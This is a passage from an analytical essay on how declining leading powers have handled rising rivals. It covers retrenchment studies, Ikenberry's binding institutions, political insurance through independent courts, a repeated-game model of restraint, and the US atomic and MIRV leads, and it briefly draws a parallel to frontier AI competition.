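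*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the same two scholars, reports that between 11 and 15 of the 18 states retrenched (61% to 83%), depending on how strictly the term is defined. War broke out close to the transition in one to four cases. Six of the 15 retrenching states later regained their old rank, and none of the other three did. Democracies were about as likely to retrench as other governments.

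Declining great powers reduced their military personnel by 0.8% over five years, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1%. Their military spending still grew on average, but by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for the others. They were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Those in steep decline signed about twice as many alliance agreements as the average.

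The evidence that declining powers usually retrench is stronger than the evidence that retrenchment helps them recover. If retrenchment made no difference and six of the 18 states were going to recover regardless, there would still be about a 27% chance that none of the three that did not retrench recovered. If only 11 states truly retrenched, and all six recoveries were among them, the chance that none of the other seven recovered falls to about 2.5%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how four doubtful cases are classified. MacDonald and Parent's *Twilight of the Titans* (2018) repeats the claim that only states that retrench have regained their position, but this does not prove that cutting back will restore a leader's position.

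States that retrench may also have had an easier time to begin with. MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, list four conditions that favour it:

- local allies are able to take over the work of containing rivals
- giving up one commitment does not endanger the others
- military technology and geography favour the defender
- the state ranks low among the great powers, and so has to react quickly or drop out altogether

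Every state with three or four of these conditions in its favour retrenched, compared with between 44% and 67% of those with two or fewer. But a state with good allies and defensible borders is also more likely to recover, whatever policy it chooses. The last condition suggests that a top-ranked state will adjust more slowly than average, because it has further to fall.

Zelikow also questions the data. The article's 18 cases became 16 in the book, and neither the United States nor China appears among the decliners. By the study's GDP-based measure, China did not decline during the Great Leap Forward, when a failed attempt to industrialise starved tens of millions of people, nor did the United States during the 1970s. Zelikow thinks decline is partly a belief, and would rather collect episodes in which a country seriously debated its own decline. Including China would have complicated the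 findings because its responses varied. During the famine its government broke with Moscow and attacked India, but after the chaos of the Cultural Revolution it sought a reconciliation with the United States. Critics had already questioned the reliance on GDP in *Correspondence* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012), an exchange with MacDonald and Parent. According to Zelikow, MacDonald and Parent answered that GDP is objective and that no other measure works across all periods and places. He expects that a larger, more subjective list would still support their main argument.

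Defense One (2018) notes that the book's cases include both dominant and middling states. This matters for the United States, which has had the largest economy in MacDonald and Parent's data since it passed Britain in the 1870s. At most one of their cases can therefore involve a state that lost first place.

MacDonald and Parent's results probably conflict less with the bargaining theory of preventive war than they seem to. Powell's model predicts that war is most likely when power shifts rapidly and by a large amount, whereas MacDonald and Parent find that states that fall faster retrench more and are more likely to avoid disputes. But a state can slip from third to fourth in economic output without any sudden change in its chance of winning a war, so a list of changes in GDP rank may include few shifts as large as those Powell describes. Even if states normally respond to economic decline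 by retrenching, that may be a poor guide to what a government would do if a rival were about to acquire a decisive weapon.

Recovery can also create danger. After military defeat and revolution in 1904–05, Russia retrenched with great success. It gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. Its national income reached 97% of Britain's. In 1912 it began a large military programme that it expected to complete in 1917. Zelikow argues that this success encouraged Russian leaders to be tougher in the next Balkan crisis, and the same revival frightened Germany. Russia's retrenchment thus helped to produce the most disputed case of preventive war, Germany's decision to fight in 1914.

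### When rivals prey and when leaders help

A declining leader may hesitate to cut back because a rising rival could take advantage. Joshua Shifrinson's *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018) argues that the rival's response depends first on whether the declining state might be useful against another great power. If so, the rival has reason to support it. If not, the rival has reason to weaken it further, and how aggressively it does so depends on the declining state's armed forces. Shifrinson's central claim, quoted in The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019), is that a rising state preys less intensely the more the declining one can punish it.

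Shifrinson's two main cases are Britain after 1945 and the Soviet Union from 1983 to 1991. Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States* reports his finding that the Soviet Union supported Britain's efforts to remain a great power for much longer than historians had believed. A strong Britain might have been a useful counterweight to the United States. The United States had no comparable use for a strong Soviet Union in 1990 and exploited its weakness to make lasting gains in Europe, including a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons protected it from invasion but did not save its position in Eastern Europe.

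If Shifrinson is right, a declining leader can safely give up distant commitments but should keep enough strength to hurt a rival that tries to exploit its decline. It also benefits if a third power worries the rising state. When there are only two great powers, as in his Soviet case, the declining one has nothing to offer the other as a partner.

Leaders have often helped their future rivals to rise. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein attributes this to politicians' time horizons. Trade and cooperation with a rising state bring benefits now. Any threat from it is years away and may never appear, because nobody knows what the state will want once it is strong. A leader who expects to be in office for a few years, or who faces a more urgent enemy, will usually take the immediate benefit and leave the risk to a successor. Meanwhile, the rising state has good reason to look harmless.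 Edelstein's cases include Britain's dealings with Germany and the United States, and Europe's dealings with Germany between the wars.

Duan, in *Power transition in process*, adds that dominant states have trouble telling which country will become the challenger, partly because rising states conciliate them early on. This creates a timing problem for Gilpin's theory, because a preventive war would do the leader the least harm while the rival is weak, when the leader is least sure that it has a rival. If the leader waits until the threat is obvious, a war would do it much more harm.

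Leaders with short time horizons are reluctant to sacrifice anything today for safety later. This makes them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to accept restraint if it means giving up present income or influence for rules that will protect the country in 20 years. Edelstein's argument therefore implies that such leaders are more likely to drift than to choose either consolidation or restraint.

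### Britain, the United States and Germany

Around 1900 Britain faced two rising industrial powers at once. It gave way to the United States and competed with Germany.

Britain and the United States could have gone to war. They came close in 1861, when an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer, the *Trent*. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain submit its boundary dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed. In a 1901 treaty, Britain let the United States build and control a canal across Central America alone, giving up the claim to equal treatment it had held since 1850. It then brought home most of its warships and garrisons from North America and the Caribbean.

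Germany began to build a large battle fleet in 1898, and Britain set out to stay ahead. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier designs obsolete, and it then built more ships of the new type than Germany did. It also reduced the number of its enemies by allying with Japan in 1902 and reaching agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour, but no British government took up the idea. Britain had already won the naval race when it went to war in 1914, after Germany had attacked France and Belgium.

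The two policies depended on each other. Britain could move ships it no longer needed in the Caribbean to the North Sea, so restraint towards one rising power helped it consolidate against the other. DiCicco and colleagues cite Chan's observation that by the time of the Venezuelan dispute Germany had become the greater threat to Britain. A leader with only one serious rival could not free resources in this way by conceding to a lesser one.

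Scholars give several reasons why Britain treated the United States and Germany differently. Power-transition theorists say that the United States was content with the British-led order and wanted only a bigger share of its benefits. They also mention the two countries' shared institutions, America's distance from European affairs, and British investors' profits in America. Geography seems at least as important. The German fleet lay a day's sailing from the English coast, and a Germany that dominated the continent could have built a much larger one, whereas American power threatened mainly Canada and some islands that Britain could hardly have defended anyway. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these explanations matters.

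Accommodation was also risky, because Britain had no guarantee that the United States would remain friendly after it became stronger. Britain conceded the canal and naval control of the region without getting anything that could have stopped later demands, which is the commitment problem that Fearon describes. The United States went on to fight on Britain's side in two world wars, but a British minister in 1901 could not have known that it would.

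### What so few cases can establish

Great powers have responded to decline in different ways. Britain accepted American supremacy without fighting, so decline does not compel a leader to attack. Germany's conduct in 1914 is a reason not to assume that a declining power will always adjust sensibly.

Estimating how often war occurs is much harder. Even if MacDonald and Parent's 18 cases were random draws from all possible declines, one to four wars among them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%. The cases are not random draws, because several come from the same few decades in Europe, where one state's decline was another's recovery, and a single war can count as evidence for many pairs of states.

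Governments also choose their policies with the likely results in mind. A state that expects a preventive war to fail will not start one, and a state that expects rivals to exploit any retreat will not retrench if it can avoid it. The observed wars and retreats are mostly those that somebody thought would succeed, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen if a less well-placed leader tried the same thing. Rhamey defends power-transition research on the grounds that scholars have responded to the shortage of cases by testing the theory on regional powers and civil wars. These tests add data, but from conflicts in which no state stood to lose world leadership.

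The comparison is weaker for the United States for two further reasons. Only one leading power since 1870 has lost first place in economic output, and that happened before nuclear weapons existed. These studies also count only declines that lasted at least five years, while the fear about frontier AI is that a lead of months could disappear, or become permanent, before a government decided what to do.

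## Binding rules made while still ahead

When Britain let the United States build and control a Central American canal in 1901, the Americans promised to keep it open to all nations' ships on equal terms, but accepted no wider limits on their power in the region. A leader can try for a better bargain while it still has plenty to offer. It accepts limits on its own power, and other states accept rules that it hopes will protect it when it is weaker. Bill Clinton recommended this in a 2003 speech at Yale, arguing that the United States should build rules, partnerships and habits that it would want to live with once it was no longer the only superpower.

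The political scientist Ikenberry (2000) developed the fullest theory of this bargain in *After Victory*, drawing on the settlements that followed major wars.

### What the leader gives and gets

In Ikenberry's account, a state that wins a major war gains a windfall of power and has three choices. It can dominate other states, winning every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that they accept.

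Weaker states have reason to distrust the last of these offers, because the leader could still dominate or abandon them later. The leader therefore gives up some of its freedom of action by joining alliances and organisations that give the others a voice and are hard to leave. In return, the weaker states accept the order, and the leader has less need to force them. As governments adapt to the institutions and build further commitments on them, alternatives become harder to set up, so the institutions might outlast the power that created them.

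Binding rules appeal to the leader because it expects to decline. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a published exchange about Ikenberry's book, Jervis, Nau and Schweller quote his description of the winner as "sitting on a declining power base". The winner gives up some gains now so that the rules will keep benefiting it for longer than its power alone would.

Weaker states that expect the leader to decline might do better to wait and bargain later. Ikenberry raises this puzzle and answers that a very large gap in power also makes them keen to reduce the risk of domination or abandonment immediately. He compares the result to a constitution, which limits what a party can do after winning an election. The losers can accept defeat because their losses are limited and not permanent. If an international institution worked this way, it would ease the commitment problem, because a stronger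 successor could not use all its strength.

Ikenberry thinks how far a leader can go in making binding rules depends on the size of its advantage and on whether the states involved are democracies. A leader that is far ahead can give up short-term gains for long-term ones, and other states want protection from it more. Outsiders can see how a democracy makes its decisions and can lobby to change them, and Ikenberry thinks democracies find it harder to back out of institutions they have joined.

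Both conditions are discouraging for a leader whose advantage is already eroding. It has the most to offer when it is furthest ahead, but that is also when it feels the least need for protection. By the time it worries about a successor, other states have less to fear from it and may be able to choose another patron. And if the successor is an autocracy, the state that matters most does not meet the condition about democracy.

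### Three postwar settlements

Ikenberry applies the theory to three settlements in which the leading state tried, with increasing ambition, to tie the great powers together.

| Settlement | Leader | Conditions | Ikenberry's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Britain | Smaller advantage than America's in 1945; mostly undemocratic states | Some restraint through institutions, but a general security guarantee failed |
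| 1919 | United States | Smaller advantage than in 1945; democracies among the Western victors | A bargain was within reach, and the leaders missed it |
| 1945 | United States | Very large advantage; democracies in the West | A dense and lasting set of institutions |

After Napoleon's defeat, the proposed guarantee failed mainly because the governments involved could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander of Russia, whose foreign policy was personal and eccentric, was the most obvious example. In 1919 European leaders feared both American domination and abandonment, and tried to draw the United States into a security commitment. Ikenberry blames the failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubborn ideas about law, poor use of American power and conflicts between the allies, rather than on the underlying conditions. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations,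 the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

Three cases are very few for a theory with two variables, and only 1945 clearly meets both conditions. Explaining 1919 by individual mistakes also makes it hard for any failure to count against the theory. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, notes that Ikenberry concentrates on modern states that are not predators, so the cases offer little evidence about a leader that would rather plunder.

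In the 1945 case, Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, disputes that American leaders set out to build a liberal order. In May 1942 President Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister that four great powers should police the world and that every other country should disarm. If one of those other countries threatened the peace, the four could blockade it and then bomb it. The Cold War soon made that plan, and the United Nations with it, largely unworkable. NATO came later, as a response to the Soviet Union, so it may have begun as an ordinary alliance against a common enemy rather than as a leader's insurance against losing its lead.

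Ikenberry accepts that the Cold War encouraged cooperation and that this makes it hard to tell how much the institutions contributed. He therefore gives considerable weight to what happened when it ended. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998), he argued that realists (scholars who explain international politics mainly by power) overlooked binding institutions and American restraint, and so wrongly expected the Western alliances to weaken without a Soviet threat.

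He even thinks Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because the West's institutions reassured them, by making Western states less likely to take advantage of the Soviet Union. Shifrinson reads the same events as a rising power exploiting a declining one. Whatever Soviet leaders believed, NATO then expanded eastwards. If a declining state trusts its rivals' institutions to protect it, those rivals can still change the rules without it.

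### Whether rules hold the strong

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, called the book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that institutions such as NATO can effectively limit a dominant state. His main argument is that an institution controlled by a strong state can bind weaker members but not that state, while an institution the strong state does not control has no power to bind anyone. He attributes the West's long peace to trust in American intentions, and thinks the institutions lasted because of that peace.

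Glaser (2019) develops the objection, arguing that when a powerful state breaks a rule, others may be less willing to cooperate with it afterwards, but when the stakes are high enough, the benefits can far outweigh that loss, particularly because they come first. Those are also the cases in which weaker states most need the rule to hold. Schweller's examples include President Eisenhower's refusal to back Britain and France in the Suez crisis of 1956, and President Nixon's opening to China without consulting Japan. Glaser grants that these examples arguably miss the core of Ikenberry's argument, which is about weaker states' wish to protect themselves from the dominant power itself.

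Trachtenberg agrees that NATO made an American withdrawal from Western Europe less likely, because a permanent alliance of many countries carried more weight than a promise from Washington. But he finds little sign that it stopped the United States from acting as it liked. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–62, the Americans planned with Britain and France, in a body outside NATO, for the possibility that the Soviet Union would cut off access to the city. They were also ready to act alone, and kept a separate military command in Europe that would let them do so.

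The Europeans did sometimes get their way. In late 1950 the United States threatened not to send combat troops to the continent unless its allies accepted rapid German rearmament. The allies refused, and the United States changed course. Trachtenberg attributes this to politics rather than to NATO's rules, since the Americans could not build a counterweight to the Soviet Union without willing partners. That need limits a leader's power, and the limit should tighten as the leader declines and needs its partners more. Unfortunately for the leader, the same limit would not constrain a successor that needed partners less.

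Ikenberry already concedes part of this in his book. He writes that the United States tried to lock other countries in while leaving itself as free as possible, and claims only that the institutions inevitably set some limits on it too. Robert Jervis offers a stronger defence in his exchange with Schweller. He agrees that an institution will not stop a great power that has decided to break the rules, but thinks it has influence earlier, by affecting what the state wants and can do. Officials get used to cooperating, and businesses that profit from the rules lobby to keep them. For instance, low tariffs under the postwar trade agreement increased the number of people who wanted more trade, which helped bring about the stronger World Trade Organization.

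In Jervis's most surprising example, Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet Communist Party's leading ideologist, argued in 1981 against sending troops into Poland because the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace that it could no longer change its position. The transcript shows that even in an undemocratic state, leaders can cite past commitments when they argue over policy. But the Soviet leaders had other reasons to stay out, so these commitments may not have decided the matter.

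Schweller complains that Jervis's claim is hard to disprove, because Jervis can always say that states would have broken more rules without the institutions. He proposes testing whether states follow the rules less as the leader declines. If they do, the rules depended on its power, but if they go on complying, Jervis is probably right. The outcome Schweller expects fits Robert Gilpin's older theory, which Ikenberry summarises in *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*. In that theory, a dominant state creates an order that serves its interests. Power then spreads to others while the order stays the same, until the rising states change it, often by a major war.

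Recent events complicate the test, because the United States has turned away from the order it led. Trachtenberg begins with Vice President Vance's speech in Munich in February 2025, which attacked European governments for betraying democratic values. Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, spoke of an "epochal rupture" with the United States. This seems to favour Schweller, because Europe's confidence depended a good deal on who governed in Washington, and no institution prevented the change. Ikenberry (2019) had already revisited his theory in *Reflections on After victory*, in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China.

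China is the most relevant case for a leader that expects to lose its place. Ikenberry argued in a 2008 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Rise of China and the Future of the West," that the Western order is easy to join and hard to overturn. He argued that China could grow rich inside that order but would face a large group of wealthy states if it tried to replace it, and he urged the United States to strengthen the order before American dominance ended. Glaser objects to this general line of thought because the order has always been partial. The Soviet Union was outside it, and China joined the trading system but is the target of America's Asian alliances. So the United States has bound itself mainly to its friends, while the state most likely to overtake it has accepted few of the same limits.

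### Rulers who expect to lose office

Domestic politicians face a similar choice, and scholars have many more cases of it to study. A governing party can keep judges and officials under its control, or it can make them independent and lose some of its own disputes. Ramseyer's *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994) argues that politicians choose independence when they expect elections to continue but do not expect to win them all. American parties take turns in office, so each benefits from judges the other cannot control. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, so it had less reason to make judges independent.

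Ginsburg (2003), in *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, described judicial review as political insurance, in which a government gives up some power while in office in return for protection when it is out. When South Korea wrote a democratic constitution in 1987, none of the main contenders could be sure of winning the presidency, and the country got a strong constitutional court. Taiwan's ruling party was more secure as democracy approached, and its constitutional court was weaker at first.

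Governments can also insulate agencies by writing their structure and procedures into law so that the next government cannot easily redirect them. Insulation also constrains the party that imposes it, so De Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, concluded that it appeals most to parties that rarely win. A party that expects to return to office soon may prefer to keep its flexibility and rely on mutual moderation. Similarly, a declining leader can rely on its rival's interest in reciprocity if it expects to regain the lead, but otherwise it needs rules that are hard to undo.

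The broadest evidence supports the insurance theory. *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2014) examined 204 countries between 1781 and 2011 and found that electoral competition explained adoption better than foreign influence or the spread of ideas. But it is easier for a government to create a court than to obey it. *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence* (Popova, 2010) compared Russia with Ukraine, where elections were more competitive, and found that competition had made Ukraine's courts less independent. A government afraid of losing may want the insurance of independent courts, but it may also want judges who will help it win.

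Safeguards that a governing party sets up just before leaving power have often failed. After losing the election of 1800, the American Federalists created 16 new circuit judgeships and filled them before leaving office. Thomas Jefferson's party abolished the posts in 1802, and the Federalists never won the presidency again. They had more success with an older institution, the Supreme Court, where John Marshall, whom they had just made chief justice, served until 1835. In October 2015 Poland's outgoing parliament elected five judges to the country's constitutional court. The new president refused to swear any in, although the court ruled that three of the appointments were valid, and the next parliament installed its own choices.

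South Africa fits the theory less well. In the early 1990s the National Party, which had run apartheid, could not expect to win an election once black South Africans had the vote. It negotiated for a bill of rights and a constitutional court, and both survived 30 years in which the African National Congress won every national election with a majority. The ANC had little need of insurance during most of that time, but it had called for a bill of rights before the negotiations began, and it wanted investment and goodwill from abroad. So a successor may keep a rule for reasons other than fear of losing power.

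### A repeated game

A small repeated game illustrates when insurance can work. The game is loosely based on two models of parties that compete for office, Alesina (1988), *Credibility and Policy Convergence in a Two-Party System with Rational Voters*, and Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), *The Dynamics of Political Compromise*, but its numbers don't come from either paper.

Two sides have agreed not to exploit a lead, and one of them leads in each period. If the leader keeps the agreement, both sides get 0. If it breaks the agreement, it takes 1 and the other side loses 2. The discount factor is again 0.9. The present leader will lead in each later period with probability q, regardless of who led in earlier periods. After one breach, restraint ends for good and whoever leads takes 1 in each period.

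After a breach, the present leader can expect this much in each later period:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−2) = 3q − 2

A payoff of 1 in every later period is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 today. Breaking the rule now is therefore worth

1 + 9 × (3q − 2) = 27q − 17

Keeping the rule is worth 0, so the present leader keeps it only if 27q − 17 is at most 0, which means q is at most 17/27, or about 0.63.

The rival leads in each later period with probability 1 − q. When its turn comes, breaking the rule is worth

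1 + 9 × [3 × (1 − q) − 2] = 10 − 27q

so it keeps the rule only if q is at least 10/27, or 0.37.

| Present leader's chance of leading in each later period (q) | What it gains by breaking the rule | What the rival gains by breaking it when ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.6 | −11.6 | The present leader breaks it |
| 0.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | The rule holds |
| 0.2 | −11.6 | 4.6 | The rival breaks it |
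| 0 | −17 | 10 | The rival breaks it |

The rule holds only when each side expects to lead a fair share of the time. A leader that expects to trade places with its rival can use the rule as insurance. A leader that expects to fall behind permanently wants the rule most, since a lasting rule is worth 17 to it when q is 0, but its successor then has no reason of its own to comply. If the present leader can see that the rival will break the rule at the first opportunity, it gains nothing by holding back today, so it takes its payoff of 1 while it can, and the rule fails before the lead changes hands.

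Each side's beliefs about its chances matter as much as the true odds. If each side really has an even chance of leading but expects to lead 70% of the time, neither keeps the rule. A government or company that believes its own optimistic forecasts is unlikely to value the rule as insurance against falling behind.

For both sides to keep the rule, exploitation must also hurt the side that is behind more than it helps the leader. If that side loses only 1, exactly what the leader gains, no value of q makes both sides keep the rule. If it loses 5, the rule holds for any q between about 0.19 and 0.81.

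Real leads tend to persist, whereas this game draws a new leader at random each period. Suppose that whoever leads keeps the lead into the next period with probability s. With the same payoffs, the rule holds if s is at most 8/9, meaning leads last nine periods or less on average. More patient players can tolerate longer leads, up to an average of 19 periods at a discount factor of 0.95. If a period is a year, even 19 is short for great powers, which can lead for generations. Parties that face an election every four or five years meet the condition far more easily. Political insurance is therefore a weaker guide to what states will do than its record in domestic politics suggests.

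### Holding a successor to the rule

If the decline is permanent, the successor needs a reason to comply other than the hope of mutual restraint. One possible reason is that the rule brings benefits the successor would lose by breaking it. In the game, suppose the successor will lead in every period from now on, and other states reward it with cooperation for as long as it complies. If they withdraw that cooperation in the period after a breach, the cooperation must be worth at least 1.11 per period to the successor, slightly more than the 1 it could take by exploiting its lead. This is the most hopeful reading of Ikenberry's claim that China would gain from joining the Western order. It depends on the other states staying united and having something the successor cannot get by force.

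A stronger outside power can also enforce the rule. After the Second World War, Britain and France expected West Germany to recover and become too strong for them. Some American officials thought European institutions could contain it, but Glaser points out that the British and French did not believe this and wanted the United States to provide for Western Europe's security. A leader that loses first place to the strongest state in the world has no comparable outside power to call on.

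Jervis suggests another route, which is influencing what a successor will have available when it is tempted to break the rules. He cites research on why Britain, Germany and the United States did not use chemical weapons in the Second World War. Their armed forces disliked these weapons and had neglected them between the wars, so using them was less attractive when war came. He also thinks NATO helps to explain why Germany has no nuclear weapons, since the alliance met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. Trachtenberg gives more credit to American pressure, and says West Germany was made to accept its non-nuclear status in 1963. On either account, a state that has never built a weapon must do so before it can break the rules by using it, which gives other states time to respond.

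## Two weapons leads that ran out: the atomic bomb and multiple warheads

Holding a rival to a limit on a weapon is easier before the rival has built it. The United States had that opportunity twice, from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb, and from 1970 to 1974, when it alone deployed missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. American officials expected to lose both leads, but they disagreed about when, and about whether to use each lead while it lasted or trade it for limits on both sides.

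### How long the monopoly would last

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project for the government, warned that any country with good scientists and industry could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. In 1948 the CIA judged mid-1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most likely. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who had not yet heard about the test repeated the mid-1953 estimate.

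Groves relied partly on denying the Soviet Union uranium. He believed it had little good ore of its own, and in 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy ore from the Belgian Congo and other producers. But Soviet troops found over 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, and Soviet engineers learned to use poorer ores from Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied the American design. Restricting the supply of uranium may have slowed the Soviet programme, but by far less than Groves had expected.

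If Groves's forecast was right, the United States could wait to see how relations with Moscow developed, but if Bush and Conant's was right, it had to bargain or threaten almost immediately.

### The Baruch Plan

The physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about an arms race in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. The United States did not propose international control until after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the debate that followed as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

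The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do harmless work, such as medical research. An inspector who found a nationally run enrichment plant would not have to determine its purpose, because its existence would break the rules. According to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, with no immediate punishment.

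Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, added punishments that no country could veto. He also kept the order of steps that favoured the United States, under which it would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the world had agreed on controls and put them into effect. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a blog post, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order: a treaty banning the bomb, destruction of all stocks within three months, and inspection to be worked out afterwards.

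Either order of steps would have required one side to trust the other when it was most exposed. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory, revealing targets to American bombers, while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Under any timetable, the United States would also have kept an advantage, because it would still have known how to make a bomb after disarming, while the Soviet Union would have given up trying to learn.

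Moscow had other reasons to refuse. It expected the United States and its friends to hold a majority in any international authority, and it could not have blocked them without a veto. Stalin had also put his secret police chief in charge of a crash bomb programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not impose the plan against Soviet opposition. Talks continued without agreement until the Soviet test in 1949.

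Some writers think a better offer might have succeeded, for instance if Roosevelt had approached Stalin in 1944, as Bohr wanted, or if Baruch had left the Acheson–Lilienthal report alone. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". The two governments had conflicting interests worldwide, distrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of agreement. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Washington offered. He is probably right, but that doesn't make the Baruch Plan a fair test of restraint, because the plan required the Soviet Union to give up the means of catching up before the United States limited itself.

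### The case for an ultimatum

Some people proposed enforcing control by threatening war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control and be prepared to fight if it refused, though he expected Moscow to give in. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann openly favoured preventive war, as did several air force officers.

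The logic of preventive war strongly favored early force, because the Soviet Union was about to gain a great deal of power in one step and could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. Officials guarded the number so closely that nobody formally briefed Truman on it until April 1947. American planners also knew little about where the Soviet nuclear plants were, so they could not have counted on a small strike to destroy them.

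The Soviet Union could have responded to an American attack in any case, because its army stood in the middle of Germany. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the air force's plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would neither force a surrender nor seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. If the United States had attacked, it could therefore have lost the allies it was trying to protect.

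In April 1950 Truman's advisers considered and rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. They thought that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government give up, and that Soviet forces might still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant, and that even a victory would leave the problem of building a decent order. Truman enforced the rejection a few months later, when the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week.

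NSC-68 instead called for a large build-up before mid-1954, by which time it forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs, enough to do terrible damage in a surprise attack. The United States already had about 300 bombs in 1950 and stayed far ahead in numbers for more than a decade, but its technical leads were harder to keep. It tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion.

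Losing its atomic monopoly turned out to be bearable for the United States. The monopoly had not stopped Stalin from blockading Berlin in 1948, so losing it reduced American influence less than people had feared. Some historians think having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which would count as a serious harm. But the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe. A preventive war would have killed millions of people to stop a danger that deterrence later contained, although nobody could have been sure in 1948 that deterrence would work.

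### Several warheads on one missile

By the late 1960s the United States was losing its lead in missiles. It had 424 land-based intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 90 in 1963, and 1,054 to 1,028 in 1969 (Potter, 1977, *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*). In 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,299, while the American total had not changed.

A new technology, multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), offered a way to make up the difference by letting one missile drop several warheads on separate targets. Two extra warheads cost far less than two extra missiles. President Johnson had authorised the development of MIRVs in January 1965, partly so that American missiles could overwhelm expected Soviet anti-missile defences.

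MIRVs also gave an advantage to whoever fired first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one missile in its silo. With single warheads, the attacker uses two missiles for each one it destroys. If each missile carries eight warheads, one missile can destroy four. A country that fears an attack then has reason to launch its missiles before it loses them.

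Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, shows that the State Department and Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, saw early that the Soviet Union would have to copy the multiple-warhead (MIRV) programme, and opposed it for that reason. The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Four days later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson had to postpone the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), at which he might have proposed a ban on MIRVs.

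Gerard Smith, who headed the US arms control agency under President Nixon, wanted to offer Moscow a combined freeze on new missiles, MIRVs and missile defences, which he called "Stop Where We Are". In June 1969, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, he asked whether both countries would be better off with MIRVs in ten years. He thought both would be worse off, because Soviet missiles could carry heavier payloads. Nixon called the freeze a gimmick, and General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said a halt to testing would not benefit the United States. Nixon never let Smith present the proposal to the Soviets.

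### Two offers that could not meet

Congress wanted a ban on MIRVs, so the administration proposed one in April 1970. It would have prohibited testing and deploying them but allowed both sides to make them, and it would have required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a ban on making and deploying MIRVs that allowed testing and involved no inspectors.

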